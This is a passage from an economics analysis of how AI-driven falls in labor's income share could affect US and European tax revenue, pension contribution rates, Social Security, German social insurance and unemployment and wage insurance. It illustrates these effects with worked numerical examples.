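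The estimates are much less reliable than the theorem. To get them, Autor and Kausik have to pick a specific formula for output and assume that its technology term stays the same when the labor share changes. In the simplest version of their formula, the wage-maximizing share is one divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour. With capital of $200 per hour of work, that is about 19 percent. If the same capital is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm is negative, and pay is highest when labor receives everything. A country's wage-maximizing share can't depend on whether capital is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars, so it would be unwise to rely on the 2.4 percent.

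The assumption of competition matters even more. Autor and Kausik accept that if market power lowers the labor share, wages should fall too, because output does not rise to compensate. The cable company's employees gain nothing from its higher prices, and they pay more for cable. Whether a falling labor share is good or bad for pay therefore depends on its cause, which is unsettled. Even if average pay rises, people in particular jobs can be worse off.

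### Jobs in 2026

Executives can report what AI did at their own firms, which national statistics can't show. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees. The executives reported how much AI in particular had changed their firm's workforce and productivity, and what they expected for 2026. To estimate national totals, the researchers reweighted the answers to match the US economy's mix of industries and firm sizes, and gave more weight to firms with more employees.

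The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026. Large companies expected cuts, and smaller ones expected modest growth. The executives also expected the share of routine clerical jobs in employment to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years, partly offset by a rise in the share of skilled technical jobs. On average they credited AI with raising labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025, but the gains implied by their reported revenue and employment were smaller, from roughly 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services to 0.8 percent in high-skill services.

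Baslandze and colleagues call the employment effect small. It is small relative to total employment, but it could be large relative to job growth. The United States has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, so a loss of 0.4 percent, near the top of the executives' range, would be about 540,000 jobs a year, or 45,000 a month. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

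The survey probably misses some of the effect. An executive whose firm loses customers to a competitor that uses AI may blame weak sales for the resulting job cuts. Startups too new to be in the sample could add jobs or take them from other firms. The answers are also a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

Payroll figures are more recent but don't identify causes. The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment nonetheless fell to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labor force. The biggest losses he lists were in leisure and hospitality (31,000 jobs) and transportation and warehousing (13,000). Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. The surveyed executives most often described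 AI as replacing office and administrative work, but that work is spread across many industries, so these figures could easily hide changes in it.

Economists read the same report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", saying that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said firms were neither hiring nor firing much. Part of the disagreement is about how many new jobs the country needs. The labor force shrank by a million over the year. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the latest three-month average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to stop unemployment from rising.

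Neither reading rules out AI. Firms may be using it to avoid hiring, which causes few layoffs. Slow hiring with low unemployment would also occur if fewer people were looking for work, and the November figures are consistent with both explanations.

### How fast automation could go

All this evidence comes from an early stage of adoption, and forecasters disagree sharply about what comes next. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change how they work. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. A good deal of office work is open-ended.

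Baslandze and colleagues' survey of executives suggests that AI adoption is still limited. More than 40 percent of the firms surveyed did not invest in AI in 2025. Forty-two percent of firms cited immature technology as a reason for holding back, and 36 percent cited an untrained workforce. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, less than the cost of a typical full-time employee.

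The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, AI could also do most of the new jobs that displaced workers might move into.

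Even if the forecast about capabilities is right, it does not cover when a hospital or an insurer would reorganize around such a system. The argument about slow organizations is also incomplete, because a new company built around AI has nothing to reorganize and can take customers from established firms while they are still retraining their staff. The wage bill could then shrink faster than would be expected from existing firms' adoption plans.

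### What had shrunk by December 2026

The American labor share has clearly shrunk, even after allowing for relabelled income, but total wages in dollars are still growing. Rainey reports that hourly wages in November were 3 percent higher than a year earlier. Job growth at the 2026 average adds about half a percent, so total wages rose by around 3.5 percent, slightly less than inflation of 3.7 percent. Their purchasing power has therefore stopped growing and may have begun to fall, but the gap is too small to be sure.

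Employment fell in November but has not shrunk over the year. Total personal income is still rising, and grew 0.7 percent in October according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), but that total includes dividends, rent and government benefits as well as pay. AI may have contributed to the fall in the labor share since mid-2025, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of prices rising faster than wages.

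## Income tax and general government revenue

Most governments tax wages more heavily than capital income, what people and companies earn from owning shares, machines, software or buildings. When AI moves income from workers to owners, tax revenue can therefore fall as a share of the economy, even if total national income does not fall. According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, governments rely on taxing labor when they need money because economists consider it hard to move. A company can book its profits in another country more easily than its employees can emigrate.

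### The gap between two tax rates

Suppose a country taxes wages at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent, and workers receive 60 of every 100 of national income. The government collects 21 from wages and 8 from capital, or 29 in all. If 5 of those 100 then shift from workers to owners of capital, it collects 19.25 from wages and 9 from capital, or 28.25. Revenue falls by 0.75 percent of national income.

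The starting labor share makes no difference to this result. Each point that moves used to yield 35 percent and now yields 20, so the government loses the difference:

revenue lost, as a share of GDP = (tax rate on wages − tax rate on capital income) × fall in the labor share

The government loses tax revenue worth 1.75 percent of GDP on the lost wages but recovers 1 percent of GDP by taxing the owners' income, for a net loss of 0.75 percent. If it taxed wages and owners' income at the same rate, the shift from one to the other would not reduce its revenue.

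The formula measures revenue as a share of GDP, so it doesn't show whether the government collects more or less money. If the economy also grew by more than about 2.7 percent, the government in this example would collect more than before the shift. It would still be 0.75 percent of GDP short if its costs had grown with the economy. Much of the disagreement about AI and tax revenue arises because some people compare revenue with its earlier level and others compare it with GDP.

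At the same rates, the 1.7-point fall in the US business sector's labor share in the year to mid-2026 would have reduced tax revenue by about a quarter of one percent of that sector's output. A loss that size is easy to miss among the usual fluctuations in tax receipts.

### The example firm's tax account

The example firm dismissed 40 people who earned a combined 4 million a year and paid 35 percent of it, or 1.4 million, in tax. If the full 4 million became capital income taxed at 20 percent, the government would collect 800,000, which is 600,000 less. In practice, the change in revenue depends on who receives each part of the money.

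The firm's owners get 2.5 million in added profit. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21 percent and long-term capital gains at up to 23.8 percent, compared with a top rate of 37 percent on labor income (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). The firm owes 525,000 in corporate tax, which leaves 1.975 million for its shareholders. If it pays all of this to wealthy individuals as dividends, which the US mostly taxes like capital gains, they owe another 470,000. The government then collects 39.8 percent of the added profit, more than the 35 percent it took from the wages.

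The gap between the tax raised from wages and from profits depends heavily on who owns the shares. Axios points out that much capital belongs to tax-advantaged retirement accounts and charitable endowments. The investment blog Bayesian Investor estimates that taxable shareholders own only a quarter of the stock held in the United States. In that case, shareholders owe about 118,000 instead of 470,000, and the total tax on the profit is 26 percent. Taxable shareholders would have to own about three quarters of the shares for the profit to yield as much tax as the wages did.

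If the firm keeps the profit and its share price rises, shareholders owe no tax on the gain until they sell. Bayesian Investor suggests that owners sell only about 4 percent of stock in a typical year. Savers pay income tax when they withdraw money from many kinds of retirement account, so some of this revenue is delayed by decades rather than lost.

The AI supplier receives the other 1.5 million. If it spends like Anthropic, about 290,000 goes to its own staff, who pay roughly 102,000 in tax at the 35 percent rate. The remaining 1.21 million is hard to trace through data centers, chipmakers and power companies. A 20 percent tax on all of it would raise 242,000, but that is an overestimate if the supplier imports its chips. The supplier may owe no profit tax, since AI companies can make operating losses even while their revenue grows rapidly.

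| Annual tax on the 4 million, in thousands | Before | After, supplier at home | After, supplier abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 workers' wages | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| The firm's added profit | 0 | 525 | 525 |
| The firm's shareholders | 0 | 118 | 118 |
| The supplier's staff | 0 | 102 | 0 |
| The rest of the supplier's revenue | 0 | 242 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 987 | 643 |

The government loses about 30 percent of the revenue if the supplier is at home and 54 percent if it is abroad. If the shareholders also live abroad, the government may be left with only the 525,000 in corporate tax.

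If competition forces the firm to pass the 2.5 million on to customers through lower prices, the added profit disappears, along with the 643,000 of tax on it. But if the customers spend their savings at domestic businesses that pay out 60 percent of their receipts in wages, the government collects 525,000 on those wages and 200,000 on the remaining capital income. The total of 725,000 is slightly more than it would have collected from the firm and its shareholders.

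The table covers only taxes on income. Transformer cites the tax scholar Bogenschneider, who argues that governments would also lose sales tax, VAT and property tax, because only humans pay them. This argument overstates the loss, since the owners of AI companies are humans who also pay tax on what they buy.

The largest unknown is what happens to the workers. If all 40 find new jobs at their old pay, the government gets the 1.4 million back and keeps the new taxes.

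### When public services grow with the economy

Whether lower revenue relative to GDP causes a deficit also depends on government spending. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model both revenue and spending in the European Union. They chose Europe because most countries there tax labor more heavily than capital and use taxes to pay for health care and education. They measure everything as a share of value added, which is close to GDP and equals what an economy produces minus the materials it uses up.

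Their main equation is budget arithmetic. With L for the labor share, S for spending on public services and the EU's tax rates in 2023, it becomes:

deficit = S − 0.370 × L − 0.196 × (1 − L) − 0.196 × (1 − S) − other items

The subtracted terms are taxes on labor, capital income and private consumption. "Other items" covers the remaining taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. The deficit excludes interest on government debt. In 2023, S was 18.3 percent and L was 51.9 percent.

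If the labor share falls by one point, the deficit rises by 0.174 points, the difference between 37.0 and 19.6 percent. If public services' share of the economy falls by one point, the deficit falls by 1.196 points, because the government spends one point less and also taxes the private consumption that replaces it. A change in public services' share therefore affects the deficit almost seven times as much as an equal change in the labor share, so the outcome depends mainly on how much governments decide to spend on services.

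Bastani and colleagues treat production as a large set of tasks, some of which capital can do. AI increases the number of tasks capital can do. They infer from capital's share of income in each sector that it already does about 54 percent of tasks in private business and 22 percent in public services. In their benchmark scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Doing a task with capital initially costs 20 percent less than paying a person.

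These shifts lower the overall labor share by about 4.5 points. Multiplying that by the 17.4-point gap between the tax rates, as in the 35 and 20 percent example, gives a revenue loss of 0.79 percent of value added.

Wages nevertheless rise by 2.8 percent. Firms can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed world price, but the number of workers is fixed, so competition between firms passes the savings from automation on to workers. Capital income grows by 23 percent, partly because there is much more capital. The government collects more from both workers and capital owners, but its total revenue grows more slowly than the economy.

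Higher wages also make public services more expensive. A hospital has to match what its nurses could earn elsewhere, even if it has automated less than private firms. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. In the benchmark, the cost of a unit of public services rises by 1.5 percent, so the effect on the deficit is small.

The remaining choice is how much to provide. Under one rule, the government keeps the number of school places, hospital treatments and hours of care fixed. Under the other, it provides as much as households would want if they paid the cost themselves, so services grow as people get richer.

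| EU benchmark scenario | Services follow demand | Services held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +12.3% | +14.0% |
| Quantity of public services | +11.3% | 0 |
| Effect of services on the deficit | +0.09 points | −2.45 points |
| Effect of the lower labor share on the deficit | +0.79 points | +0.91 points |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

When services follow demand, the economy is 12 percent larger, but the deficit is still nearly a percentage point higher. Bastani and colleagues note that this increase in the deficit is about two thirds as large as the rise in age-related public spending that the European Commission projects for 2022 to 2070.

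If public services stay fixed, the deficit shrinks by about 1.5 percentage points. But private consumption grows by 17 percent while people get no additional schooling or health care from the state. Voters may not accept this for long, and richer households might start paying for private care instead.

Neither rule is a forecast. Public services could grow by 7.3 percent, a level between the two rules, without changing the deficit. So automation can pay for more services at existing tax rates, as long as those services grow more slowly than the economy.

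When public services expand with demand, automating them faster doesn't stop the deficit from rising. If private firms automate as in the benchmark, the deficit rises by 0.83 points when the public sector does not automate at all and by 0.92 points when it keeps pace with private firms. Faster public automation makes services cheaper to produce, but the economy also grows faster, so people want more services, and all of the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. If services are held fixed, faster public automation increases the budget improvement from 1.29 to 1.78 points.

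The results vary across Europe mainly because tax rates do. Slovakia taxes labor 29 points more heavily than capital, and its deficit rises by 1.43 points when services follow demand. In Luxembourg the gap is about 7 points and the deficit rises by 0.41. The ranking is less certain for countries with many self-employed people, whose earnings count as capital income in the benchmark. When Bastani and colleagues count two thirds of those earnings as labor income, the deficit still rises in every country, but Greece drops from the second-largest increase to the twenty-third.

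### Foreign owners

So far, the model has assumed that residents own all the capital. But Europe might buy its AI from foreign companies, as the example firm does. Bastani and colleagues test this by letting foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds. Residents then own about 80 percent of the total capital.

If the government taxes only residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points whether public services are held fixed or follow demand. Holding services fixed no longer prevents the deficit from rising, because income that goes abroad isn't subject to the capital tax or the consumption tax. Letting services follow demand adds little to spending, because residents are only slightly richer and want few additional services.

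The result depends on where governments can tax the income. If they tax capital where firms use it, so that foreign owners pay too, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 points when services are fixed. Even with fixed services, the result is worse than with domestic owners, because foreign owners don't pay European consumption taxes on what they buy in their own countries.

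### What the European estimates leave out

The model holds employment constant and assumes that workers whose tasks are automated move immediately to other work. In reality, mass layoffs would leave some people without wages to tax and entitled to benefits. If 2 percent of workers lost their jobs and drew benefits worth half of average pay, those benefits would cost about 0.5 percent of value added, which is more than half the size of the deficit increase in the benchmark.

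Job losses could also change policy. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* argues that they may have no automatic effect on the budget apart from the effects of productivity growth and the distribution of income. It argues that they would, however, put pressure on politicians to help. The claim about automatic effects is doubtful for countries with generous unemployment insurance.

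Wages would not necessarily rise either. They fall when Bastani and colleagues hold the amount of capital fixed instead of letting firms rent more. The changes in the deficit are then smaller, but in the same directions.

The deficit could shrink instead if cash benefits grew more slowly than the economy. The main estimates assume that pensions and other cash benefits, which came to 17.6 percent of value added in 2023, grow at the same rate as the economy. If governments raised them only in line with prices, spending on them would fall by about 2.0 points as a share of value added. If benefits followed wages, it would fall by about 1.5 points. Either saving is larger than the 0.87-point increase in the deficit, so a government could let public services follow demand and still offset that increase by letting pensioners' incomes grow more slowly than the economy. This calculation keeps the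 number of recipients constant, which is optimistic for an ageing continent with job losses.

### High earners and the price of AI

The main European model also treats all workers as identical and assumes that competition prevents AI companies from earning monopoly profits. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, have examined both issues for the federal government. The brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger et al., 2026) cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be the hardest hit.

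Governments lose more tax per dollar of pay when high-paid jobs disappear, because income tax is usually progressive, with higher rates on higher incomes. Suppose people pay 10 percent on their first $50,000, 20 percent on the next $50,000 and 40 percent on anything above that. A lawyer who earns $500,000 pays $175,000 in tax. Ten clerks who earn $50,000 each have the same total pay but owe only $50,000 between them. Replacing the lawyer costs the government 3.5 times as much as replacing the clerks. If the lawyer finds another job at half the pay, the lawyer's tax bill falls by 57 percent, to $75,000.

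Progressive rates can also increase revenue. If a firm replaces the ten clerks with two engineers on $250,000 each, the wage bill stays the same and income tax rises from $50,000 to $150,000. The executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected a shift of this kind, but their answers covered only the next few years, so RAND could still be right about the longer term.

RAND's publications differ on how much federal revenue comes from taxes on labor income. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, attribute 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 to individual income and payroll taxes and describe both as taxes on labor income. Part of the individual income tax falls on capital income, so Wenger's figure of about two thirds, somewhat below Korinek and Lockwood's three quarters, is more plausible.

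RAND's four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell AI at cost. Price and Suresh consider a world where AI displaces all human labor and a transitional one where it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

If AI is sold at monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profit. Price and Suresh conclude that the government would have to roughly double the corporate tax rate to match what it takes from labor. If AI is available at cost, companies that use it can undercut many existing firms while making little profit. Prices and profits fall, and tax receipts may fall with them even if the country produces as much as before. Price and Suresh also warn that even if displaced workers find jobs with similar pay, the shock to revenue would be equivalent to that of a recession.

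A simplified example, with illustrative numbers that are not RAND's estimates, shows how the two questions interact. A country has income of 1,000 billion, of which 600 billion is wages. It taxes wages at 35 percent and other income at 20 percent, so the government collects 290 billion. AI then takes over work that firms used to pay 60 billion for, and costs almost nothing to run.

| Tax revenue, starting from 290 billion | AI at monopoly prices | AI at cost |
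|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find jobs at their old pay | 302 billion | 290 billion |
| Displaced workers find no jobs | 281 billion | 269 billion |

Revenue is lowest in the bottom-right case because the 60 billion disappears from both wages and profits. The country still produces the same goods, but they now sell for 940 billion, about 6 percent less, so the government's 269 billion buys what 286 billion used to buy. Its purchasing power has fallen by a little over 1 percent, compared with 3 percent in the monopoly case.

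Cheap AI lowers prices as well as tax receipts, so it is less damaging than the fall in receipts suggests, unless the government has large debts. Interest and repayments stay the same in dollars when prices fall. Price and Suresh recommend stabilizing total spending in the economy if this happens, but with caution, because doing so could add to the debt.

The simplified version also leaves out the time workers spend looking for jobs and the customers businesses lose when people stop earning. Both would make the early years worse than the table shows.

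### How far the labor share would have to fall

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, expects most displaced workers to find new jobs and thinks worries about the tax base are overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* calculates how far the labor share would have to drop before federal revenue fell below its starting level.

ITIF starts with a labor share of 57 percent, an average tax rate on labor income of 17 percent and total revenue of $4.7 trillion. It then assumes GDP grows about 4.4 percent a year including inflation, the average from 2004 to 2024. If the labor share holds steady, revenue rises with GDP to about $4.9 trillion after a year. For each year, ITIF lowers the labor share one percentage point at a time and subtracts the lost labor tax until revenue falls below $4.7 trillion.

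For revenue to fall in the first year, the labor share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent. If the labor share then stopped falling, growth would lift revenue above its starting level within a year. To keep revenue below that level, the labor share would have to fall to about 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent in the tenth. The next table reconstructs the ten-year result from ITIF's method, using a GDP of $27.7 trillion in 2023.

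| Trillions of dollars | Start | Year 10, labor share 57% | Year 10, labor share 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 27.7 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Labor income | 15.8 | 24.3 | 8.9 |
| Tax on labor income | 2.7 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Other revenue | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Total revenue | 4.7 | 7.2 | 4.6 |

ITIF calls such a collapse close to implausible because the labor share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over 73 years. The share recently fell 1.7 points in a single year, but even at that pace it would be about 40 percent after a decade.

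The arithmetic is correct, but the benchmark is far too easy to meet. If revenue stayed at $4.7 trillion for ten years, the government would be much poorer because prices would rise. If inflation averaged 2.4 percent, it would need about $6 trillion in the tenth year to buy what $4.7 trillion bought at the start. By that standard, revenue would be too low once the labor share fell to about 40 percent, which is roughly where it would end up at its recent rate of decline.

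In ITIF's model, any fall in the labor share creates a shortfall if spending keeps up with GDP. A labor share of 47 percent in the tenth year would comfortably pass ITIF's test, with revenue of about $6.5 trillion. But the government would collect about $720 billion a year less than if the share had stayed at 57 percent, a gap of 1.7 percent of GDP.

ITIF also exaggerates the loss by subtracting the tax on lost wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them. A 7 percent tax on those profits would keep revenue in the tenth year above $4.7 trillion even with a labor share of zero. A country where nobody earned a wage would then pass the test, so passing it is very weak evidence that the government could pay for what it does.

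When growth is fast, comparing revenue with its level without AI gives an especially different result from comparing it with GDP. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, the labor share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent by 2030 and GDP is 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that total labor income is then almost exactly what it would have been without AI. With tax rates of 35 percent on labor income and 20 percent on capital income, revenue would be about 22 percent higher than without AI. If spending rose with GDP, however, the government would be short by 2.2 percent of GDP.

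Estimates for the actual US tax system suggest more modest gains. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, with the shift from labor to capital income limiting the gain (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). Reason (2026) puts the extra revenue at $1 trillion a year by 2036 in an optimistic scenario, and notes that AI could also help the tax authority find people who don't pay what they owe.

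## Social insurance and benefits tied to a job

Social insurance schemes usually have their own accounts, funded by contributions on wages. A general budget can offset weak revenue from one tax with revenue from another, but when contributions fall, a pension scheme that depends on them has to raise the rate, cut benefits or draw down its reserves.

### The pay-as-you-go balance

A pay-as-you-go scheme collects the contribution rate times the average wage times the number of workers. It pays out the average benefit times the number of retirees. Setting the two equal and dividing by total wages gives the rate at which the scheme balances:

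contribution rate = (average benefit ÷ average wage) × (retirees ÷ workers)

The country in the pension example has a wage bill of 600 billion and a 20 percent contribution rate. Suppose it has 12 million workers who earn 50,000 each and 6 million retirees who receive 20,000 each. The average benefit is 40 percent of the average wage and there is one retiree for every two workers, so the contribution rate is 40 percent times one half, or 20 percent.

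If AI pushes everyone's pay down by 10 percent but nobody loses a job, the wage bill falls to 540 billion. If the law links pensions to the average wage, pensions also fall by 10 percent, so retirees share the loss and the scheme still balances at 20 percent.

Now suppose that pay stays the same but 10 percent of workers lose their jobs. The wage bill again falls to 540 billion. The remaining workers still earn 50,000 on average, so pensions, which are linked to wages, stay at 20,000. The scheme is 12 billion short unless the rate rises to 22.2 percent.

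| | At the start | Pay falls 10% | Employment falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 million | 12 million | 10.8 million |
| Average wage | 50,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| Wage bill | 600 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| Average pension, linked to wages | 20,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of pensions | 120 billion | 108 billion | 120 billion |
| Contribution rate needed | 20% | 20% | 22.2% |

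If half of the 1.2 million people who lost their jobs retired early on full pensions, the rate would have to be 24.4 percent. A legislature could instead keep the rate at 20 percent by linking pensions to the total wage bill, so that each retiree received less when employment fell.

Many schemes link pensions only partly to wages. In the United States, new pensions follow wages, but pensions already being paid follow prices (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). If one pension in 20 is new each year, a 10 percent pay cut lowers the average pension only to 19,900 in the first year, so the example scheme needs a rate of 22.1 percent. If AI instead raises pay by 10 percent, the same rule helps the scheme, which would need a rate of only 18.3 percent.

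### Social Security

American employees and their employers each pay Social Security 6.2 percent of the employee's earnings, up to a ceiling of $184,500 in 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). Together they pay at most $22,878 a year per employee.

There are now about 2.6 workers for each beneficiary. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) expects this ratio to fall to 2.3 by 2034 and 1.9 in 2075. Costs are 15.37 percent of taxable payroll, so the formula implies that the average benefit is about 40 percent of the average taxable wage. Holding that percentage constant and changing one other factor at a time gives a rough comparison of the effects of ageing and AI.

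| What changes | Cost as % of taxable payroll |
|---|---|
| Nothing (2026) | 15.4 |
| 0.4% fewer workers, about the most that executives expected from AI in 2026 | 15.4 |
| 6% fewer workers, the harshest scenario in Dynan and colleagues | 16.4 |
| Ageing to 2034 | 17.4 |
| Ageing to 2075 | 21.0 |

The Social Security Trustees project a peak of 20.45 percent, so ageing alone would account for slightly more than the whole rise. The scenario with 6 percent fewer workers, in which job losses build up gradually and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital, would add only one percentage point on top of the cost of ageing. A 6 percent loss of payroll tax would have cost the program about $79 billion in 2025, increasing that year's $160 billion shortfall by about half.

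Social Security can't raise its own contribution rate. It has been covering its shortfalls from reserves, which were $2,561 billion at the end of 2025. The Trustees expect the retirement fund to run out in the fourth quarter of 2032, when its income would cover 78 percent of scheduled benefits. If Congress changed the law to combine it with the disability fund, the date would move to the third quarter of 2034 and the share covered would rise to 83 percent. If Congress does nothing, benefits will have to fall to match contributions, and a smaller wage base would make that cut earlier and larger.

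Social Security's financial outlook worsened in 2026 for reasons that have little to do with AI. The projected 75-year shortfall rose from 3.82 to 4.42 percent of taxable payroll. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) attributes 0.35 percentage points of the increase to lower birth rates. Lower immigration and a tax cut also contributed. The Trustees now expect productivity and earnings to grow faster over the next decade than they did a year ago, which improves the program's finances. If they have already allowed for AI, its effect is most likely included in this faster growth.

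### Germany's contribution rate

Germany balances its social insurance budgets mainly by raising the contribution rate. The combined rate for pensions, health care, long-term care and unemployment insurance has risen from 35.6 percent of contributory income in 1990 to 42.3 percent in 2026. The government's council of economic advisers, the Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft, expects it to reach 45.4 percent in 2030 and 49.7 percent in 2040 if the law stays the same. In its report *Sozialversicherungen unter Reformdruck* (2026), the council attributes the rise to ageing.

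Employers pay about half of these contributions. If the rate rises as projected by 2040, someone who earns €50,000 will cost an employer another €1,850 a year, but employers won't pay contributions on AI services. Ageing therefore gives German firms another reason to automate. If they replace workers, contributions will be collected on fewer wages, which would push the rate up further for everyone else.

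In *Social Reforms in the AI Transformation*, a paper from the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters and Kullas (2026) warn that German social insurance will be more than €50 billion short in 2027. They expect AI to widen such shortfalls in the long term by moving income from wages to capital, but the €50 billion does not measure that effect. The Bundesbank's *Public finances Monthly Report* (2026) attributes Germany's rising contribution rates to growth in spending.

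Ageing is expected to add 7.4 points to the contribution rate by 2040. AI would add roughly as much if it reduced contributory income by about 15 percent while spending stayed the same. A 6 percent reduction would add 2.7 points, close to what ageing is expected to add by 2030.

Lower pay would also reduce some of the spending, because German pensions and unemployment benefits follow wages. It would do less to reduce health insurance spending, which depends partly on nurses' pay but also on things like the price of new cancer drugs, which doesn't fall when office workers earn less. The Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft finds that advances in medical technology drove most of the recent increase in health insurance costs.

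Küsters and Kullas expect AI to slow hiring before it causes large layoffs. They cite US data in which projected employment growth for people entering the labor market is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of exposure to AI. They accept the German pension commission's projections for the coming years but want the law to require a review whenever labor's share of income or the contribution base crosses a set threshold.

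The governing coalition promised in July to pass the commission's proposals by the end of 2026, according to the federal government (Bundesregierung 2026). One proposal would raise the pension contribution by two percentage points from 2028 and invest the money. Böckler Impuls (2026), a newsletter from a foundation close to the unions, reports the objection that this would reduce people's spending power and slow growth. The investments would give future pensioners part of any income that shifts from wages to capital. But the fund would still be funded from wages, so it is most useful if Germany builds it up before the wage base shrinks.

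### Unemployment insurance

When people lose their jobs, unemployment insurance loses contributors and gains claimants at the same time, whereas pension costs jump only if many of those people retire early. Suppose a US state's unemployment insurance program collects $200 a year for each of a million workers, or $200 million. It normally pays $8,000 each to 20,000 claimants, which leaves a surplus of $40 million. If another 30,000 people lose their jobs, contributions fall to $194 million and benefits rise to $400 million. The program's balance worsens by $246 million, of which $240 million is extra benefits and only $6 million is lost contributions.

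States fund unemployment benefits mainly through payroll taxes, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the think tank Equitable Growth. Federal rules effectively require states to tax at least the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, a minimum that has not changed since 1983. Some states tax much more of it. In a state that uses the minimum, an employer pays no more tax for an employee earning $200,000 than for one earning $10,000, so the tax works almost like a flat charge per employee.

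Employers who have laid off more people generally pay a higher tax rate, up to a limit. Suppose the example firm, which dismissed 40 of its 100 workers, is in a state that taxes the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. The rate is 1 percent for firms with a clean record and at most 5.4 percent for any firm. At the top rate, the firm's bill rises from $7,000 a year to $22,680. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. If each of the 40 workers collects that much, their benefits cost $132,000. The firm would have to pay the top rate for about seven years to cover that, and it is saving $2.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* says more generally that limits on the rate can spare firms with many layoffs the full cost.

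A firm pays nothing for jobs it never creates. The example firm's new competitor needed only 60 people from the start, so it has dismissed nobody and can keep a low rate. If it drives the example firm out of business, 100 people can claim benefits, and because the example firm is no longer there to pay a higher rate, other employers eventually pay for them.

States build up unemployment insurance reserves for bad years. When the reserves run out, states can borrow from the federal government and repay the loans through higher taxes on employers. This works well for recessions, because employment recovers afterward. If the lost jobs don't come back, employers pay the higher taxes on fewer employees, which makes each one more expensive to employ.

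A state's unemployment fund can recover even if the people it paid are still out of work. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, so the 30,000 people in the example would stop costing the fund anything within about half a year.

### Insurance against a worse job

Unemployment insurance also gives little help to people who quickly find a new job at much lower pay. Wage insurance would cover part of the difference. The economist Robert Litan proposed it during the Obama administration, in *Wage insurance* (2016), as an idea that both parties might support. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) sets out a costed plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.

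The cost of wage insurance depends mostly on how many people AI displaces and how much less they earn afterwards. Suppose, as an illustration separate from Litan's own cost estimate, that 540,000 people a year move from jobs paying $60,000 to jobs paying $45,000, and the insurance covers half the gap for two years. Each person would receive $15,000 in total, and the program, once fully running, would cost $8.1 billion a year, or about 0.07 percent of the payroll that Social Security taxes. With ten times as many people, it would cost about 0.7 percent.

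Wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find another job, so it could cost the least when AI did the most damage to employment. *Resilient by Design* proposes two levels of support for this reason. If AI caused only short spells of unemployment, displaced workers would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, support would focus on a guaranteed income, with less effort to push people toward jobs.

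### People who never build a record

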